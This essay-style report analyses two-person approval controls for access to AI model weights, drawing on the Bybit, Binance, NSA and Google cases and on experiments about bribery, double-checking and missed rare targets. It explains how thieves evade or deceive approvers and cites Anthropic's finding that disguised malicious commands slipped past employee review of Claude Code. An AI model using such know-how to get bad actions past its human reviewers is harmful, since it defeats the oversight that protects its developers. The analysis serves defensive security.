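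*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) points out that requiring three signatures added little protection because all the signers used the same compromised website. Suppose, for illustration, that three signers each miss 2% of bad transactions, independently of one another. All three would then miss only eight in a million. If they all rely on the same false screen, the chance that all three miss a bad transaction can be close to the chance that one does. An AI company that adds a second or third approver has the same problem if every approver reads requests in one internal tool, because an attacker who can alter that tool can alter what all of them see.

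Investigators found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems and traced the attack to Safe's, DL News reported. According to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025), the attackers removed their code from Safe's site two minutes after the theft, but investigators found it in files that a browser had saved. A company that wants to investigate a bad approval later should therefore record what the approver's screen showed as well as what the approver signed.

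The Bybit theft is a closer precedent for weight theft than a bank transfer is. No bank could cancel the transaction, and the approval gave the thieves control of the wallet instead of a fixed sum. An approved session on a machine that holds weights can give thieves control in the same way. Unlike an AI company whose weights were stolen, Bybit could see that its wallet was empty and follow the money on the public ledger.

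Rivas and colleagues suggested two remedies that would not depend on signers reading more carefully. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers, so that no signature could have replaced the wallet's program. It could also have run a separate service to check every transaction against fixed rules. Either remedy would have reduced what the three deceived signers could authorize.

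### Snowden and the NSA's two-person rule

Approval rules bind only people who have to ask for approval, and system administrators often don't have to, because they need broad and lasting access to keep computers running. Edward Snowden had such access as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of its secret files. The security company Sophos wrote that he used his own administrator access and also talked colleagues into giving him their login details, though Snowden has denied tricking anyone.

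The fullest public account of what the NSA did next is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit that the government released in redacted form in 2017. According to the audit, about 1.5 million documents were taken between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the NSA began 40 measures to guard against insiders, under the name "Secure the Net". One of them required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms. Two years later, the agency told congressional committees that it had completed 34 of the 40.

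The auditors examined seven measures that they considered especially important. The NSA had fully implemented two and partly implemented two, but had not carried out the other three effectively. Two-person access was one of the partly implemented measures. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry to the rooms. But at three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Someone allowed in for one repair could therefore reach unrelated equipment, which is the same weakness as in the researcher's four-hour session.

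The three failures concerned what administrators could do once they had access. The NSA had not fully introduced technology to monitor them, effectively reduced their number, or reduced the number of people allowed to move data on removable media, such as portable drives. The journalist Marcy Wheeler, quoted in Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, noted that two of these measures were meant to reduce the number of people with the kind of access Snowden had. A second person at the door of a machine room can stop somebody from taking a disk, but can't see what an administrator types at a desk in another building.

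In March 2018, nearly five years after the NSA began the program, its inspector general still listed two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms as not properly implemented, according to Sophos. These audits are good evidence that a two-person rule is hard to install in a large organization, even one with a great deal of money and Congress watching. We can learn little from them about how well the rule works once in place, because they give no public count of thefts it stopped or missed, and redactions hide most of the details.

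### Permissions that a thief can pick up

A thief can also avoid asking for approval by stealing a permission that somebody already has. Thieves did this at Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026, and took about $6.3 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they had spent five months getting into employees' computers. In September a fake recruiter persuaded one engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. From his computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two engineers who worked on the company's wallets.

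One of the two had a deployment token on his computer, a digital credential for installing programs on certain Binance systems. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the timetable from the company's report. The attackers worked from the other engineer's computer between 17:15 and 19:56, used the stolen token to install their own program, and started the theft. Between 20:05 and 20:09, five wallets sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP and large sums in other currencies.

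The attackers apparently never needed to steal the keys that sign withdrawals. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, that it had found no evidence of a key leak and that the attackers had gotten into a service from which they could submit withdrawals. Neither that statement nor Muncaster's account mentions a second person who had to approve the new program or the withdrawals. On the published evidence, one engineer's standing permission was enough, and the attackers didn't have to deceive an approver as they had at Bybit. A second approval might not have helped much if it could be given from the other wallet engineer's computer, since the attackers controlled that too.

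According to Constantin, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss, by November 3. Cryptocurrency transfers are final, but companies that handle the coins afterwards can sometimes refuse to move them. A thief who copies a weights file does not have to pass it through any such company.

AI companies also have standing permissions of this kind. A machine that serves customers must load the weights whenever it starts, and having a person approve each load would be impractical. Anyone who can install a program on that machine may be able to read the weights without requesting a session. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do. It did not say how many exceptions there were or whether any applied to two-party control.

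### Whether cloud-provider staff count as insiders

Staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not need Anthropic's approval to enter their own data centers, where machines run Claude. Anthropic's security standard does not promise to protect its weights from insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". The meaning of "insider" is disputed, and it determines whether Anthropic has promised to protect them from thousands of people at cloud providers.

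The critical essay that started the dispute argued that only Anthropic's own staff are insiders. If so, the standard's promise of protection against corporate spies must cover an executive-backed spying team at one of these companies, and the essay's author doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team. He also objected to treating everyone with access to the machines as an excluded insider. He estimated that this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and other readers had expected 50 to 100.

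An Anthropic employee replied that "insider" commonly includes people who are not on a company's payroll. He took the excluded group to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and thought more of them worked at Anthropic than at its partners. He thought the standard covered data center staff who could reach the machines but had no such authorization, and believed the weights were well protected against them. He said he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security, and could not explain why the definition refers to systems instead of weights.

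His version divides people sensibly, but it doesn't match the definition. A technician who can open a server has access to a system that processes weights, whether or not anyone has authorized them to read the weights. If cloud staff are insiders at all, the published wording seems to exclude many of the people he said it covered. The critic's reading avoids this problem.

The two sides also disagreed about what someone in a data center could do. Defenders of the cloud providers pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can log in and read customers' data. NCC Group, the security firm that employed Rivas and colleagues, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic answered that blocking logins does not rule out tampering with hardware. A chip has to work on the weights in unencrypted form, and he thought a moderately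 skilled team with unlimited time at a typical server rack could extract them. The review is good evidence that Nitro would stop a dishonest administrator at Amazon. It is weaker evidence that Nitro would stop a team with tools and an executive's protection, and it does not cover Google's or Microsoft's machines.

Such a theft may be unlikely. The critic's own guess was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others thought this far too high, because executives could go to prison and the company would lose its customers' trust.

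Anthropic's two-party control does not cover a person who opens a server in someone else's building, because that person never sends Anthropic a request. The company has to rely on its partners' controls. Under its 2025 report, partners must have protections equivalent to its own, including measures against insiders, access logs, code review by more than one person, and approval before anyone deploys a model. These requirements give cloud staff an approver, but that person may work for the same cloud provider as the requester.

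## Approvers who are colleagues of the requester

At an AI company, the approver and the requester are often close colleagues, because the people best able to judge a request to access model weights tend to be on the requester's team.

A good approver must be independent, and competent enough to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one. An independent approver gains nothing by saying yes, loses nothing by saying no, and relies on evidence that did not come from the requester. A guard from another building may be completely independent but have no idea why a researcher would need a checkpoint, while a teammate may understand the request perfectly but find it awkward to refuse.

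### How arsenals and banks find suitable approvers

The two technicians in a nuclear maintenance bay are colleagues too, often from the same unit. The armed forces screen them and require each to report worrying behavior in the other. A technician who objects to a step can also point to the written procedure, which is easier than accusing a friend.

Even screened colleagues sometimes cover for each other. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews, who had either cheated or known about the cheating and kept quiet. They might have reported a colleague for tampering with a missile, but the reliability program that screened them had not made them report one another for cheating.

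Banks depend more on separation of duties, dividing a transaction among several people so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it. A trader agrees a deal, and staff in another department confirm it, pay for it and reconcile the accounts. Those staff usually answer to a different manager, so the trader has no say over their pay or promotion. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson run both trading and settlement at its Singapore office. He used his control of settlement to hide his trading losses, and the bank collapsed in 1995 after discovering that they had reached £827 million.

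A bank can separate approvers from requesters fairly easily, because many employees can learn to compare a payment with an invoice. Far fewer people can judge whether a damaged checkpoint justifies four hours of access to the weights, or whether the researcher could have found the fault in the training logs. Anthropic describes its two-party control as a form of "peer review", and for its most sensitive code it names particular teams as owners. Both arrangements make reviewers more likely to understand the work, but do less to ensure that they can comfortably refuse a request.

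A teammate who approves a request today may need the same favor next month. Refusing a legitimate request annoys someone the approver sees every day and may delay a project they share. Approving causes the approver trouble only if the requester is a thief, which is rare.

### The chance that two approvers both miss

A company that worries about this can require two approvals instead of one. The benefit depends on whether the two approvers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a fraction *p* of malicious requests, and let *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same requests. Then:

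chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

This follows from scoring each approver 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance that both miss is the average of the product of their scores. That equals the product of the averages, p², plus the covariance, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the correlation is ρ, so the covariance is ρp(1 − p).

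The table uses an illustrative miss rate of 20% for each approver.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss | Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between approvers, a malicious request is three times as likely to get through as with independent approvers. The three signers at Bybit all used the same website, so they probably belong near the bottom of the table.

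Correlation between approvers' mistakes matters even more when the company can let very few malicious requests through. In the earlier comparison with a bank, approvers of weights could pass at most one malicious request in 1,000. Two independent approvers could meet that limit if each missed about 3.2% of malicious requests. With a correlation of 0.5, each could miss only about 0.2%, roughly one-sixteenth as many.

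The formula applies only when two people both check the request. If the requester is the thief, ordinary two-person approval leaves only the approver checking, so the slip probability is *p*.

### Bribes, dice and shared rewards

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the four-eyes principle in a laboratory bribery game with 192 people at the University of Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units to favor the briber, which gave the briber 16 units and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

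Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Each member of a pair first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice stood, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received as much as a lone official, and 42% when they had to split the bribe. If two officials had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of agreeing, both would have agreed about 6% of the time.

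The formula cannot produce 47% at any correlation, because the chance that both people slip cannot exceed the chance that one does. Deciding together must have changed what the officials were willing to do. Schikora analyzed their messages and concluded that arguments about profit had crowded out concern for others.

The bribery game applies best to a thief who recruits the approver, as John Walker recruited Jerry Whitworth. Both officials in the game knew about the bribe and earned money from it, whereas a colleague who approves a thief's request usually knows nothing of the theft and gains nothing. The game does resemble an ordinary team in that the same players stayed together for ten rounds and had time to build trust.

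Other experiments have had different results. Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch required two people to agree before a bribe could be paid. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that the bribers in this experiment could not talk to each other. Group members could talk in Schikora's experiment and in one that Björn Frank and colleagues ran in China and Germany, and the four-eyes principle did not reduce corruption in either.

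Horten tested this difference with 177 people at the University of Passau. A bribe worked only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Individuals accepted 50% of the time without chatting and 52% with it, but the share of bribes that both officials accepted rose from 25% to 41%. In the formula, *p* stayed about the same while the correlation rose from roughly zero to a little under 0.6. The exact figures deserve little weight, because this is a student seminar paper and the participants played for snacks. Still, the result offers a plausible reason why the larger experiments disagreed.

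A second person's financial interest also matters. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, put people in Germany into pairs and had them roll dice in private. The first player rolled and reported a number, and the second saw that report before rolling and reporting another. Only if the two numbers matched were the players paid, and each then received that many euros. Honest pairs would have reported matches about 16.7% of the time, but the 20 pairs in the main experiment reported them 81.5% of the time. People who made both rolls themselves reported matches 55% of the time, so working with a partner made lying more common.

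Paying the second player a fixed €1, whatever the dice showed, reduced the share of matches to about 42%. An approver from a department with its own budget is more like this player, while one whose bonus depends on the requester's project is more like the second player in the main experiment. But 42% is two and a half times the honest rate, so some second players on fixed pay must have lied purely to help their partner.

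One player's openness about cheating may have encouraged the other. In five of the main experiment's 20 pairs, the first player reported a six every time, and in all five the second player reported a match every time. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players did that. The lies were small, nobody could detect them, and the money came only from the experiment's budget. People would presumably hesitate more before helping someone steal a model, but they might hesitate much less before approving a vague request so that a teammate could get home on time.

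Checking a colleague also risks losing their goodwill. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could cheat for money, and assigned each a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and invested more money with them in a later game. Leaders gained this benefit when the cheating served both people, but not when it was at the leader's expense. An approver on the requester's team who wants the same project to succeed is in a similar position to the lenient leader, and may earn goodwill by asking few questions.

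*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor whose only job was oversight might detect it, report it and impose a penalty. The second official in Schikora's experiment had only the power to refuse, and earned money by agreeing. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of independence, but together they give a company more reason to trust a separate monitor than a second participant in the same deal.

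### Honest reviewers who miss things

Most people who approve a thief's request will probably be trusting or distracted, so laboratory experiments with bribes are weak evidence of how they will behave. Hospitals are a better comparison because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a child, and both nurses normally want to get it right.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent observers to nine wards of a children's hospital, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses completed one for about 93% of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the number required, were independent.

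Nearly all the rest were "primed", meaning that the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check. Suppose a nurse holds up a syringe and says, "This is two milligrams, isn't it?" The second nurse now knows what the first expects to see, and may read the label less carefully than someone who has to work out the dose from the prescription. Westbrook and colleagues found that primed checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing the number or severity of errors. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

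There were too few independent checks to show whether they work better. The comparison was also observational, so hidden differences between patients or wards could have affected the result. Where the policy left the choice to nurses, the doses they chose to double-check had fewer and less serious errors. Perhaps nurses paid more attention when they had decided a check was worthwhile, but the situations they picked may also have differed in other ways.

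The request process itself primes the approver, who starts by reading the requester's reason for wanting the weights. An approver could reduce the effect by checking the training logs to see whether the run really crashed before reading the explanation. This would not expose a thief who had waited for a real crash. Priming could also do more damage in an AI company than in a hospital, because the nurses were looking for honest mistakes, whereas a thief can choose what the approver sees.

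A signature is poor evidence that the second person checked much. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Just under half checked the dose, and each of the other items was performed by fewer than 30%. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* also cautions that a documented check may not have been independent. An AI company that counts approvals in its logs would have the same difficulty telling whether approvers had checked the requests.

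Code review, in which programmers at software companies check each other's work, is closer to judging a technical request. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 freelance developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and on average they found a little over two. More experienced developers were not reliably better at it. If each reviewer misses about two-thirds of the flaws, even two fully independent reviewers would both miss a typical flaw about 44% of the time.

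In a 2022 online experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, asking reviewers to concentrate on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Most of the 150 participants had at least three years of professional experience. An approver focused on whether a project will finish on time may similarly overlook signs of theft that would be obvious to someone looking for them.

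In both studies, the reviewers were not friends with the programmer and did not share a deadline with them. They missed vulnerabilities because of limited skill or attention, which a company cannot fix by choosing approvers from another department. The vulnerabilities were also ordinary programming mistakes, whereas a malicious colleague would try to hide a vulnerability.

### Two engineers and the people around them

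Two criminal cases give some idea of how insiders at AI companies behave. Neither involved model weights, and approval of access by a second person is not central to the public account of either case.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files about the supercomputers' chips and software. He pasted the contents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice until December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. By then he had founded a technology company there without telling Google.

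On three days that December, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his office building, which made it look as though he was at work in California when he was in China. Prosecutors charged only Ding, and the colleague may have thought of the scans as a small favor for someone skipping work. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

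The badge is the part of the case most relevant to choosing approvers. Ding already had access to the files, so he needed no help to copy them. A colleague did help him with the badge, which looked harmless, and the colleague did not have to know about any theft. Approving a teammate's routine request for weights could look just as harmless.

The OpenAI case is still open, and the accused engineer has not been convicted. On September 30, 2026, the company's staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, plugged into a USB port and wrapped in toilet paper. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that it had been installed about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer there since July 2025, near the room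 on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings in it. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

Prosecutors have also said that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). On November 24 a judge granted him bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The government has since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, 2026, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

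*How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that he accessed or took any weights. Cross also reports that a team that searches for hidden surveillance equipment found the device in a routine sweep. Whoever planted it, the team did not have to suspect a colleague or refuse one a favor to find it, because searching the room was its job. In 2025, Anthropic had listed both surveillance devices planted in offices and the coercion of employees among the threats to its weights. Two-party control does little about planted devices.

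### The case for asking a teammate

A strong argument for peer approval is that outsiders, though independent, can't tell when a technical reason makes no sense. Suppose an attacker takes over a researcher's account and asks for a production model's weights "to lower the learning rate for customer chats". The learning rate sets how far each weight shifts in a training step, so it has no role when a finished model answers customers. A teammate would see the problem at once, but a security officer might approve the request because it sounds technical and comes from the right account.

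Teammates also know things a request form leaves out. They may know that the run never crashed, that the researcher moved to another project last month, or that she is on a flight and not at her desk. An outsider could look some of this up, but might not think to check.

This argument supports using peer approval to stop hackers and employees from unrelated departments. Anthropic's standard is meant to stop the same people, so its use of peer review fits its stated aim fairly well. The argument is much weaker for a thief on the approver's own team, who can write a reason that any expert would accept. The approver's expertise is then less useful, while friendship and a shared deadline still make the approver more likely to approve.

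Under the formula, an outsider can be a better second approver than another teammate, even if the outsider is worse at judging requests. For example, if one teammate misses 10% of malicious requests, adding a second who also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, reduces the chance that both miss a malicious request to 5.5%. Adding an outsider who misses 40%, but whose misses are unrelated to the first teammate's, reduces it to 4%.

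No AI company has published miss rates or correlations for its approvers, so nobody outside these companies can say how closely a real pair resembles this one. The outsider's advantage also depends on judging the request independently. An outsider who can't follow the request and asks the teammate whether it looks all right will probably miss the same things as the teammate.

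## Thousands of approvals a year

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so an approver's miss rate can change with the mix of requests. Malicious requests for model weights are presumably very rare, and most approvers will handle hundreds of honest requests without ever receiving a malicious one.

### How many requests there are

The United States had 3,748 nuclear warheads in its stockpile in September 2023. Crews service them on a schedule, so they know in advance which weapon they will work on and what steps the job requires. Banks handle far larger volumes. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's service for large dollar payments, carries roughly 200 million payments a year, or about 800,000 every working day, and is one of several payment systems.

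Requests for weights probably fall in between, because daily research keeps producing new ones. If, for illustration, 200 researchers each asked for one session a week, 50 weeks a year, they would make 10,000 requests. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 830 hours, less than half of one full-time job. An AI company could therefore have a person read every request, which a large bank could not do with its payments. But bank checkers get regular practice from finding honest mistakes, such as a wrong account number, while an approver who is looking for thieves may go a whole career without finding one.

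No AI company appears to publish how many times its staff request access to model weights, or how many of those requests its approvers refuse. Other large technology companies publish little comparable data. Google and Microsoft let some cloud customers approve or refuse requests by the companies' engineers to see their data. This creates a record of each request, but neither company appears to publish totals.

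### How banks choose what to check

Banks cope with their volume by giving most payments very little human attention. Many set a value limit and release smaller payments without a checker, then have auditors examine a sample of them later. Suppose a bank automatically releases anything under $1,000, and its auditors examine a random 5% of these payments. A dishonest employee who wants $1 million must make more than 1,000 payments. On average the auditors will pick one of them after about 20, when the employee has taken less than $20,000. (These figures are illustrative too.)

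A value limit works because a small payment can cause only a small loss. A thief gets the full value of a weights file from one copy, so if a session allows a full copy, no request for it is small enough to approve without scrutiny. Sampling also protects weights less well than it protects payments. Auditors who examine 5% of sessions have a 5% chance of examining the one in which the theft took place, and even if they do, the thief already has the file.

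The closest equivalent to a value limit is to sort requests by model. Anthropic already varies its protection this way. In February 2026 it applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A company could let researchers open old or weak models freely and save its approvers' attention for the strongest. The benefit would be limited, because the newest models are also the ones researchers most need to study.

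Banks also screen payments with software that compares each one with sanctions lists and the customer's past behavior. It holds any that match a list or look unusual, such as a large sum to a new recipient. A sanctions-list match on the name Jupiter helped to stop most of the payments that thieves requested from Bangladesh's central bank. Software could likewise hold a request for weights from someone who has never worked on the model. But banks can tune their screening on many confirmed frauds, while an AI company may have no confirmed thefts of weights to learn from. Screening for unusual requests would also miss a thief who asks only for the access they request every week.

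### One malicious request in 10,000

Suppose one of the 10,000 requests is malicious. The approvers are fairly good: they flag 60% of malicious requests and only 1% of honest ones. On average, a year's requests then divide as follows (again, the rates are illustrative):

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Honest | 100 | 9,899 | 9,999 |

The approvers raise about 167 false alarms for every true one, so about 0.6% of flags are correct. They seldom flag an honest request, but honest requests so outnumber dishonest ones that most flags are still false.

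If 50 people share the work, each approver flags about two honest colleagues a year and can expect to flag a thief once in 83 years. Someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99% for the careful approvers. A manager who judged approvers by their accuracy, or by complaints from researchers, would therefore rate the person who doesn't read the requests above the careful approvers.

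The flags are still well worth having. If security staff spend an hour on each of the hundred flags a year, about two a week, the company gets a 60% chance of stopping a theft for 100 hours' work, and the earlier expected-loss example valued the weights at $100 million. But the company gets the benefit, while the approver has to deal with annoyed colleagues. After a few years of false alarms, an approver may reasonably conclude that odd-looking requests always turn out to be fine, and start approving them.

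### What people miss when targets are rare

Psychologists have studied this problem mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects in a picture. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up sooner and sooner on each image.

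Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the result but gave a different explanation. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them saw each image once and could not change their answer. They missed 10% of the tools when tools appeared in half the images, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4% and 10% respectively. People had therefore noticed many of the "missed" tools, but only as they were pressing the key for "absent" out of habit.

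Experts also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), 14 radiologists at a large US hospital agreed to let researchers slip 100 test mammograms into their ordinary work over nine months. Half the test cases showed cancer, but they were so few that they raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were caught by all six. The radiologists also knew that the second reading was an experiment, but if that mattered, one would expect them to be more careful with what they thought were real patients.

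Very few experiments have used targets as rare as one in 10,000. The closest is Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs's analysis of records from a smartphone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

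*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people want more evidence before answering "yes" when targets are rare, but that rarity has no consistent effect on their ability to tell a target from other objects. An approver used to honest requests may therefore be as able as ever to notice something odd, but need it to be much odder before objecting. The size of the effect is less certain, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign that researchers have left weaker results unpublished.

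### Attempts to help people find rare targets

Most remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. Other researchers later used an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at, but this did not make their searches more thorough.

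Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by adding extra targets to the search and then showing people where each had been. In one experiment, with 32 students looking for a T or an O among similar letters, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not increase. But in another experiment, when the extra targets were all the same letter, people got no better at finding the other. A company that tests its approvers with fake requests might therefore teach them to notice only the kinds of theft its testers have thought of.

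Changing the question can remove the effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were asked which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. They missed rare targets no more often than common ones. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item was a target, the extra misses returned. An airport could not use the first question alone, because staff would have to open every bag. But a security team could pick the week's most suspicious request for weights and investigate it, even if it seemed innocent.

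Laboratory evidence on using a second person is mixed, but a large screening program gives some support for it. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms, and the second did not know what the first had decided. The second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 (82 more) and the number of healthy women called back from 2,312 to 2,842 (530 more). The nurses who told each other what to expect before a double check gained nothing from the second person, and the radiologists' independence may explain part of the difference. An AI company could copy this by hiding the first approver's decision from the second, but it would also have to accept more false alarms.

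### Whether reading a request is like searching a picture

The comparison with visual search has limits. Anyone who looks carefully can see a tool among toys, but a well-written malicious request may contain nothing suspicious, in which case approvers would miss it however common such requests were. Reading a request also takes longer than the few seconds people spent on each image, so an approver is less likely to press the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff raised the same doubt about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a 2003 study which found that rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. The 2013 clinical experiment weakens that objection, though it does not show that rarity has the same effect on people reading requests.

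There is some evidence that email attacks work better when they are rare. In an experiment with 300 emails, attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%.

The best experiment on written requests had the opposite result. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. At first a third of the proposals were unethical, but for half the students that share then fell to about 4%. Those students began rejecting ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. If people approving requests involving model weights behaved the same way, a long run of honest requests would make them more suspicious.

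Feedback may explain the conflict. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared two versions of the same letter search. As targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them if they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Without that feedback, their miss rate stayed about the same and they raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found a similar difference across many studies, and warned that laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for workers who seldom learn how they did. The students on the ethics board got no feedback either.

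Approvers do get feedback, but it is lopsided, because a researcher whose honest request they refuse will complain within the hour, while they may never find out that they approved a thief's request. Everything they learn is evidence that they should have approved more. The students also faced no consequences for rejecting an imaginary proposal. Even when only 4% of proposals were bad, bad proposals were about 400 times as common as the malicious request in the example.

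Anthropic has described a case much closer to the approval of weights. Its staff use Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs programs. The tool usually shows employees any command they have not already allowed and waits for their approval. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because employees had grown less cautious, since almost no reviews turned up anything malicious. Most employees had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

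This is one company's judgment, without a published miss rate, and its employees are reviewing work they asked for. People who approve requests involving model weights have more time and probably take the decision more seriously. Still, a long run of harmless commands led technically skilled people, at a company that worries a good deal about dangerous AI, to pay less attention. That is better evidence about approvers than any letter-search experiment, and it agrees with most of the visual experiments.

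### Thieves who ask more than once

After a refusal, a thief can ask again. If *q* is the slip probability and a thief makes *m* independent attempts, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. So:

chance that at least one attempt passes = 1 − (1 − q)^m

Approvers who flag 60% of malicious requests have a slip probability of 0.4. An attacker who tries three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one request past them. The table also gives results for more careful approvers.

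| Slip probability (q) | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. This may be about right for simple searches. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite an experiment in which missing a letter once hardly changed the chance of missing it in the same picture again. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in one set of pictures, people missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, where chance would predict 6.8%.

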